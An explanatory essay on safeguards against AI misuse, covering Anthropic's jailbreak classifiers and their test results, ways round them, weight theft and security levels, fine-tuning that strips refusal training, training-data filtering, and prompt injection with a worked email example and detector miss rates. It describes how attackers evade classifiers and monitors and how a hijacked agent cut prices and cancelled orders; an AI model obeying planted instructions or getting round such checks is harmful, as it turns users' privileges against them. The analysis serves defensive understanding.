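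If Anthropic finds misuse, it can ban the account. Its threat intelligence report of September 2026 (Anthropic (2026)) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from scams to biological misuse. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five cases of biological research that might have aided weapons development, and the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response. However, a banned user may open another account or go to a different company. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which makes it harder to get around a ban.

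The last step is to repair the classifier when Anthropic learns of a jailbreak. Anthropic has a language model write many variations of the jailbreak and retrains the classifier on them. To test this method, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date into an older and a newer half. Retraining on variations of the older half cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked more harmless biology questions, with the rate rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one graduate-level set.

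Anthropic can only fix weaknesses it knows about, so it pays people to report universal jailbreaks. The top reward rose from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026. Anthropic also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may go unnoticed for much longer.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the launch, a better result than it had forecast. Its contractors had found none in private forums either, but the company admits that they may not have got into the right ones. Anthropic also took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that paid testers reported. The delay matters because the original argument relied on quick fixes as well as on jailbreaks being hard to find.

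### What the classifier tests measured

The first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They therefore missed about 5% (4.4 ÷ 86) of the attacks that had beaten the model's refusal training, which is the miss rate that matters for a second layer. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

People were a harder test than a fixed collection of attacks. In one study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of them needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and the average was 50. In a later account, Anthropic mentions only one universal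 jailbreak from its bounty programme. That can be consistent with four people succeeding, since a person can get all eight answers by using several different tricks.

These tests don't apply directly to Opus 4. The challenge concerned chemical weapons, whereas the first deployed classifiers covered biological ones. Anthropic also warns that the deployed classifiers may have been less robust because they were smaller and it wanted them to refuse fewer harmless requests.

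Before the launch, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on about 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the prompts, which is good evidence only about known methods and those 25 questions. On two public sets of questions about hazardous biology, they blocked only 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% there because those sets leave out the most dangerous material.

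#### The 2026 version

To close the gap between the two classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with one "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question, so a code explained in the question no longer hides the answer's meaning. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

To save money, a cheaper check runs before the exchange classifier. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model produces internally as it writes. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. The probe is also a fairly different kind of layer, as its scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with the classifier's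 than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Yang found a similar advantage in pairing rules with a judge.

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack four systems with eight questions on weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

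| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

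The final system is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic. Over a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. That is an average over all customers, most of whom never mention biology, so a virologist could get far more refusals.

The improvement in security is less certain than it looks in the table. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Attempts by the same person also aren't independent, and the systems protected different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic had also changed the questions and the rewards. Together, the results from the four systems are decent evidence that checking the question and answer jointly helps, but they aren't enough to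 show that the final version is safer than the two before it.

The count of zero for the third system also depends on who was attacking. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A successful jailbreak can still make the model less useful to an attacker. Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when they were asked plainly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the jailbreak methods that had got past the earlier classifiers. Anthropic relies on this loss of accuracy in its argument about risk. The gap between the two methods is a reason for caution, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because somebody may well find a third that reduces accuracy less.

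### Ways round the classifiers

A patient user can ask questions that each look harmless and put the answers together himself. Anthropic considers this unlikely to succeed because it designed the classifiers to handle such attempts and forbids quite a broad range of biology. A real-time classifier can compare a question with the rest of the conversation, but if the user spreads his questions over several accounts, no single conversation contains the whole project.

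A user seeking dangerous help can also divide the work between companies, asking one model about equipment and another about methods. Each company then has only part of the evidence, even though its tests can be entirely accurate about its own service. The choice of model also matters within Anthropic's service. In February 2026 the company still offered less capable models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, under its lower ASL-2 protections, relying mainly on their limited ability to help with weapons.

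Some customers have permission to bypass the classifiers because they need dangerous-sounding biology for their work. Anthropic reported in February that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions, and that a few hundred other people had them. A version for the US government, available on isolated networks to people with security clearances, doesn't require the classifiers either. For these users, the protection is vetting and account control. An attacker who can get a job with an exempt employer or steal an exempt customer's access key doesn't need a jailbreak. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees rather than to everyone, which reduces the number of people an attacker could target.

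The largest known gap was in traffic that Anthropic had not thought about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this gap, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the chats in which contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. About 50,000 people had access. Outside firms had vetted them, but many of those firms lacked procedures that could have stopped even a novice attacker. One internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, a common-cause failure of two layers that appear separate.

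Anthropic later used a Claude model to search everything the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could only find what the model recognised as harmful, but the result makes it less likely that serious misuse occurred on these platforms.

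The classifiers had passed every test. Anthropic sends identical prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that all three block the same things. But its threat model didn't include the contractors' platforms, so it didn't consider whether the classifiers ran there. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

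#### Better-resourced groups

In February, Anthropic also considered teams with experts and moderate resources that might use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It had not extended its classifiers to all the requests such teams might make. It thought that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help them enough, and that blocking everything relevant would obstruct much legitimate science.

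Stopping experts is a different problem from stopping novices. Experts need fewer basic instructions, the help they want may be hard to distinguish from ordinary research, and they can work on a jailbreak for months. The five biology cases in the September report involved researchers. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, described the findings as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That is one reviewer's judgement about research that can also have peaceful uses. Five detected cases don't show what a typical attacker looks like, but they suggest that the threat from trained researchers is more than theoretical.

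### A wider scope for stronger models

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had models that could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. In June it released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to their shared system card (the document that accompanies a release). Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

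Fable 5 started with a classifier that blocked almost all of biology because, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and several states probably run weapons programmes that such a model could speed up. The company could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but that would have taken weeks or months. A less capable model answers blocked requests, so harmless users get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

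In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Users could again ask about their lab results or study for a biology exam. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, which still ruled out most professional research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier generally still flags dangerous requests, but the announcement does not give a miss rate. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September.

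Fable 5's scope thus depends much more on the subject of a request than the scope of the 2025 measures did. OpenAI also uses subject matter, though at a different stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its systems first run a filter that uses little compute to recognise high-risk topics, then apply a more compute-intensive check to what it flags. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. Topics are easier to define in advance than jailbreak attempts, but a conversation disguised as another subject may never reach OpenAI's second check.

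One of the two arguments in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety is that a model isn't capable enough to help with a harm. This is also Anthropic's main argument for the models it keeps under ASL-2. It covers every attacker who uses the model, whatever jailbreak they have, but it stops holding as soon as the model or the tools people combine with it become good enough.

### The dispute over narrow scope

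In the first months of Fable 5, a broad block denied patients and students access to the best model for questions that had nothing to do with weapons. A narrow classifier avoids this for most of them. It may also be safer, because frustrated users have a motive to look for jailbreaks and may publish what they find. In May 2025, Anthropic expected few people to have this motive, partly because its classifiers covered so little and partly because legitimate users could apply for an exemption. By the same reasoning, the broad block on Fable 5 gave many more people a motive.

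A narrow claim is also easier to prove wrong. Anthropic was able to test its claim by giving bounty hunters eight questions, defining success and paying anyone who achieved it. Nobody could design such a test for the claim that a model is safe from misuse in general. When the hunters succeeded, the company learned which part of its claim had failed and what to repair.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that concrete threat models help but fears that developers will neglect threats outside them. Writing mainly about AI systems that cause harm on their own, he objects to listing eight dangers, explaining why each is under control and concluding that the overall risk is low. The developer has prepared for those eight, so success against them is little evidence of safety against other dangers.

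Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" others to develop new weapons. By August it was asking whether the model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company says that its models may already provide significant help to people developing such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thinks that replacing experts is reasonable as the main scenario but a poor choice as the only one. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but a developer that changes its threshold after its models have improved should expect outsiders to be suspicious. An independent review would help, but the trust that can request one for Anthropic's report had not done so.

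There is a strong case for keeping a classifier narrow, because every extension blocks more harmless work. The case is weak for an assessment of total risk, which blocks no one's work and can therefore include experts, exempt customers and contractors with little downside. A broader classifier would not have protected the contractors' platforms, because the setting that switched off the existing one would have switched it off too. But a more complete list of the places where people could reach the model might have revealed the gap months earlier.

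## When the attacker can obtain or alter the model

The contractors who used Claude without its classifiers were still using Anthropic's servers, so the company could switch the classifiers back on once it noticed. It couldn't do that if somebody copied the weights and ran them on their own computers.

The account checks, classifiers and monitoring around a model are not part of its weights. A thief who runs the model on his own machines has no reason to add them, and the company can't see what he asks, ban him or patch the jailbreak he uses. A single theft therefore disables all these safeguards, however different they are from one another. Anthropic points out that the thief also gets unlimited time for the long exchanges a weapons project would need.

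Refusal training is stored in the weights, so a thief who steals them gets it too, but he can train the model further. At each step of training, a program shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model's output moves closer to them. Developers use this method to teach a model to refuse, and an attacker can use it to teach the model to comply.

The attacker's job is much easier than the developer's was, because refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described what this training adds as a minimal "wrapper" around the model's abilities. Developers have tried to make the wrapper harder to remove, but the paper reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of further training, and often within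 a few dozen.

### Theft, open release and fine-tuning services

An attacker can obtain or alter a model in three ways. He can steal the weights, which usually means breaking into a well-defended company or working there. He can download them if the developer has published them, as many do so that others can study, adapt and run the model. Or he can pay a company that offers fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer chooses. The customer uploads the examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on them and keeps that copy on its own servers.

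| Safeguard | After theft | After open release | With a fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, monitoring, account checks and bans | Gone | Gone, except where somebody chooses to run them | Still there, if the company applies them to the altered copy |
| Refusal training | The thief can remove it | Anyone with modest skills can remove it | The customer's examples may weaken it |
| Removal of dangerous text from the training data | Remains until somebody teaches the model what is missing | The same | The same, and the company can inspect the examples |
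| Protection of the weights | Has failed | Does not apply | Still there |
| Withdrawal of the model | Only if the authorities find every copy | Impossible in practice | The company can delete the altered copy |

Theft and open release remove nearly the same safeguards but give different attackers access to the model. Whoever steals a closed model's weights is most likely a skilled group, which may keep them to itself. Published weights are also available to novices who could not have stolen them. However, a developer who plans to publish can prepare by deciding in advance what the model should never learn. Either way, running a large model requires expensive hardware, which some individuals may not be able to afford.

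A fine-tuning service leaves more safeguards in place than the other two routes, but tests of the original model may not apply to the altered one. In a footnote to its ASL-3 report, Anthropic accepted that its red-team tests might be impossible to pass if it gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning. Moderation can include rejecting harmful training examples, which stops the crudest attempts, but harmless examples can also do damage. O'Brien and colleagues took models with one of the best available protections and trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the protection rapidly stopped working. A company therefore has to test the altered model as well as screen the examples.

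It may also need to test its classifiers again. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system works on numbers the model produces internally, and further training can change what those numbers mean. A customer might also use his training examples to teach the model a code. The exchange classifier can catch a code the user explains in his question, but here the explanation would be in the training data, which that classifier is not applied to.

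### RAND's five security levels

Companies that keep their weights secret have to decide which thieves to defend against. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a report on securing model weights that sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers |
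| SL2 | Individual professionals who take whatever opportunity they find |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading institutions in cyber operations, mostly state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND describes the attackers by the people, time and money they can spend. These range from about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million at SL3 to about a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion at SL5. The same intelligence agency can belong to SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly it wants the weights. A company that withstands an agency's routine attempts may therefore fail to stop the same agency later, if its government decides that the model is important.

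Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about changes to its voluntary safety policy, quotes RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. This means that no developer can honestly claim to protect its weights from every attacker.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers directly to RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help people with few resources cause mass casualties. Anthropic instead wrote its own list of attackers for its ASL-3 security standard, which accompanies the deployment measures that limit what ordinary users can get from the model.

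### Whom Anthropic's security standard covers

The standard asks whether Anthropic is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It counts these groups as in scope:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights;
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

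The exclusions cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about. They also cover insiders who work for a state or have access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic justified leaving out the state programmes and the best-resourced groups on the grounds that further tests should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The security standard therefore depends on an assumption about the model's abilities, and the company has to recheck that assumption whenever it releases a better model.

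To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One requires any employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This makes a criminal who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights, but it does much less against two employees who work together. Another control blocks unapproved software on employees' computers, which Anthropic credits with stopping "less sophisticated malware".

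The most unusual control takes advantage of the size of the weights by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Suppose a model's weights fill a terabyte, or a million megabytes. A thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours to copy them. If the company limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, he needs more than eleven days. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would reduce that to nearly three days. The delay gives the company time to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off.

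In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time. They work against someone trying to send the weights out over the company's network, but not against someone with physical access to a data centre server who can take what is stored on it.

### The amendment of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exclusion of insiders. It took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" one. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

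How much it changed depends on how the policy defines "sophisticated". An insider is sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, whatever their skill. A brilliant hacker in the accounts department without such access is therefore a basic insider.

Critics pointed out that Anthropic had not said how many employees this covered or what it meant by "systems that process model weights". On a natural reading, it could be a large share of the technical staff. They also questioned whether the safeguards would stop criminals, who remained in scope, because criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If the safeguards need not hold against an engineer with access, it is harder to believe that they hold against a gang that has stolen the engineer's password. Requiring a second person's approval partly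 answers this objection, since the gang would have to deceive or compromise that person too.

Anthropic argued that theft of model weights accounts for little of the risk from amateurs who want weapons. That is plausible if amateurs must steal the weights themselves. But others have commercial or political reasons to steal a valuable model, which may then spread to people who could not have stolen it.

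The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had weakened its standard because it could not meet it. Nothing published proves this. The company may, for example, have met the earlier standard by temporary means, but outsiders had no way to check.

#### Who counts as an insider?

Six months later the same footnote caused another dispute. Anthropic runs Claude, and so keeps its weights, in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of these companies build competing models. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this was incompatible with Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or redirect a new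 copy of the model to another machine. It is extremely difficult to stop a skilled team from reading the memory of a computer in its own building.

Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security at Anthropic, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including cloud data centres. He couldn't discuss individual partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that the amendment had put this threat out of scope. With models of that generation, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought security that screened out most opportunistic attackers was enough against them. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve it.

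This reply works only if people at the cloud companies count as insiders. Habryka had asked several people how they understood the policy, and all of them took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, while readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought 2,000 to 3,000 was too high, and later explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He didn't know why the policy was worded differently. He considered cloud staff in scope if they could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

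Anthropic may well be right about the danger. Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%, and did not think that Anthropic was being very reckless. Amazon also designs its servers so that its own staff can't reach customers' data, which makes a theft by a few employees much harder. But readers should be able to tell who falls within a policy's scope, and one of the people responsible for this policy disagreed with several careful readers about whether it left out dozens of people or thousands. By the test suggested earlier for unclear exclusions, it is fairer to judge Anthropic's promise on the broader reading.

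### What the 2026 policy claims

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one company stopped to build better protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also made the change because the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since this would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause.

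Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this separation. For the security of the weights and related measures, it comes to this:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Give novices significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
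| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research fully or speed it up dramatically | Research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and central records of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and protection even against insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive |

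The recommendations go well beyond ASL-3, covering capable states and the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. But Anthropic says that it can't commit to following them alone, and promises to stay in line with them only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. "SL4" in the policy is therefore part of a recommendation and doesn't mean that Anthropic claims to stop intelligence agencies.

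The policy also suggests that companies following a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. That would remove much of Habryka's worry through agreement instead of technology, but only if the regime could detect a company that broke its rules.

Anthropic says its models have not reached the second threshold in the table, so by its own account that threshold does not yet require SL4. However, it originally left states out of the threat model for theft because it argued that the model would not make them much more dangerous, and with Claude Fable 5 it was worried about speeding up state weapons programmes. If that concern justifies a broad classifier for customers, it also weakens the case for leaving those states out, because the classifier cannot stop a state that has the weights.

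### The European Union's security goal

Companies have mostly decided for themselves which potential model thieves to name, but the European Union has started asking developers to name them. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose the most serious risks have to set a "security goal", which specifies the attackers their security should stop. The goal has to include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer should expect given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

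The Code doesn't prescribe one of RAND's levels, so two signatories can set quite different goals. Stating a goal also doesn't prove that a company's security meets it. But the requirement makes it harder for a company to claim after a theft that its security was never meant to stop that kind of attacker. It also ties the list of attackers to the model's abilities, so a goal set for one model may be too low for its successor.

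The Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download. This is sensible, since guarding a model does little good when a better one is freely available. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If the gap stays that short, security briefly delays general access to the most dangerous abilities, and what happens after that depends on the safeguards inside the open models.

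### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tried to build a safeguard that would still work after a model was openly released. They reasoned that a model that has never learned something dangerous is harder to misuse than one that has learned it and then been trained not to reveal it. So they removed certain texts about biology from the model's training data.

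The researchers needed a filter that took little enough computing power to run on hundreds of millions of documents. They used a language model to extract a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific papers on relevant topics. The filter kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 91% of them. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. Together, the two checks took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, or 8.4% of those in the main part of the training.

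They trained several models from scratch on the filtered text, each with 6.9 billion weights, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered text. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology and the history of bioterrorism, as a proxy for truly dangerous information. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that a model could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the answers side by side. The filtered models did poorly on the dangerous topics, and no better than chance in that last version. On everything else, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

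#### How much retraining the models withstood

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either.

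This is a strong result compared with its predecessors, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which probably cost something like a hundred dollars to rent. It also used far less text than the filtering had removed. The main part of the training used 500 billion tokens, and the documents removed by the stricter filter contained about 42 billion if they were of average length. That is around 140 times as many as the attack used, though most of that text was probably harmless, so an attacker wouldn't need all of it. A well-funded group could train for far longer than the test did, and the result doesn't show how well the models would resist that.

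The models are also small, and the questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. A larger model might use the remaining biology to work out some of what the filter removed.

#### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering a model's training data does not stop people from showing it the removed information later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. They lacked particular facts but could still read a scientific text and reason about it, as any useful model must. An attacker can therefore supply the missing facts by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine.

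O'Brien and colleagues think the model would probably add little when an attacker can find the relevant paper himself. That seems right if he needs a single fact. It is less convincing if he has found twenty papers he can't understand and wants an explanation of how they fit together.

The same weakness can be useful for a model that stays on a company's servers. The company could keep the dangerous facts in a separate database and connect the model to it only for customers it has vetted.

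#### Adding circuit-breaking

To deal with information in the prompt, the researchers combined the filter with circuit-breaking, which trains the model further on harmful and harmless texts. This training changes the model's internal response to harmful text so that the model can't process that text properly, and is meant to leave its response to harmless text unchanged. Models with circuit-breaking failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer.

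The two methods fail in different places:

| Attack | Filter alone | Circuit-breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on dangerous biology | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Resists, perhaps slightly better than the filter alone |
| Further training on harmless text | Resists | Fails rapidly | The filter still protects |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
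| Further training, then answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Against any one of these attacks, the combination is at least about as good as the better of its two parts. It did better than either part against attackers who gave the model worked examples or tampered directly with its internal calculations. In the last row, it fails against an attacker who first trains the model until circuit-breaking no longer works, and then supplies the facts that the filter removed. Because he holds the weights, he can take as long as he likes over both steps without anybody noticing.

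O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology, hoping an attacker would have to undo that as well. This didn't help, and in many runs the models scored higher on the dangerous topics, possibly because the invented texts made them better at guessing answers about biology.

#### Testing the altered model before release

A developer can also carry out the attack itself before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that even then the model did not reach the "High" level of risk in its safety framework. This conclusion rests on what the model can't do, so it applies to anyone who downloads the weights, unless they can train the model better than OpenAI did.

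A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat such a test every few months and withdraw the model if the result changes. Published weights stay in circulation while training methods improve and new tools appear. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to estimate what attackers will be able to do with them years later, and cannot reverse the decision if the estimate is wrong.

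## When the attack comes through content the agent reads

So far, the attacker has been the person using the model, either through the company's service or on his own machines. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or file for any agent that later reads it. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, points out that the agent follows these instructions with the user's privileges and that the user never sees the attack.

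### An assistant that reads and sends mail

Suppose Maria, an office manager, has an assistant that can read her mail, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains an instruction to forward the annual budget to an address outside the company. If the assistant complies, it sends the budget to the attacker as well as giving Maria her summary.

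A filter for dangerous requests won't catch this one, because "Forward this file" is an ordinary request that Maria may well type herself tomorrow. It is wrong here only because the person who wrote it has no authority over her files, so a filter that checks only the words has to block both the attacker's request and Maria's or allow both.

The other safeguards against dangerous requests don't help much either. The model has no reason to refuse, the attacker has no account to ban, and access controls let the assistant open the budget because Maria may open it. Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to the way language models take in text. The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stream, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow instructions in one part and treat the rest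 only as information.

This attacker needs very little access, since anyone who knows Maria's address can write to her. He usually knows less about his target than someone attempting a jailbreak, who can watch the model's answers and try again. But he can reach many victims at once because, as Anthropic notes, one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

A model can improve against this attacker while getting worse against hostile users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But when tested as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

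### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to give different sources different authority. In a typical ranking, the instructions of the company that runs the service come first and the user's come next, while emails, web pages and files count only as information. Developers train the model on examples where these sources conflict and reward it for following the one with more authority. Maria's assistant should then recognise that the request to forward the budget came from an email, ignore the request and finish the summary.

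OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail. The defending models earn rewards for resisting the attack and for finishing their original task, since a model that ignored all email would be safe but useless. Against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one test. GPT-Red also got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

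OpenAI has used these attacks in training since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no increase in wrongly refused requests. Maria can't learn much from that figure because it covers only attacks whose text arrives in the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates when attacks arrive through tools and outside content. The figure is also weaker evidence about other attackers because GPT-Red's attacks helped to train the model.

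Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may also be mostly one attack repeated thousands of times.

Ranking depends on a trustworthy user request. If Maria pastes a stranger's text into her own message, the model may give that text the same authority as her own words. Ranking also causes problems when users want an agent to obey a document, such as an installation manual. The model then has to work out which of the manual's instructions the user meant to authorise, and a very cautious model will stop too often.

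### Detectors

Like the classifiers against jailbreaks, a detector can still work after an attack has fooled the model. Anthropic uses classifiers in its browser agent to look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Many of its products run probes that inspect an email or web page before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In Maria's case, the probe might flag the sentence in the email, and the auto mode classifier might stop the budget from being sent.

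Anthropic's test results show roughly what share of the attacks that beat the model also get past the probes. In coding tasks, Claude Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 0.56% of attempts without the probes and 0.18% with them, so the probes missed about a third. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, they missed about 72% (5.11 ÷ 7.14). For Claude Mythos 5 in coding tasks, they missed about nine in ten. These ratios compare separate test runs, and the last is based on only about 35 successful attacks in each run, but they still differ too much for a single miss rate to describe the probes.

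Anthropic says that the probes and the action classifier fail independently because the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out. That is a good reason to expect their misses to overlap less than those of two similar judges, but Anthropic does not publish the separate miss rates that would let outsiders check the claim.

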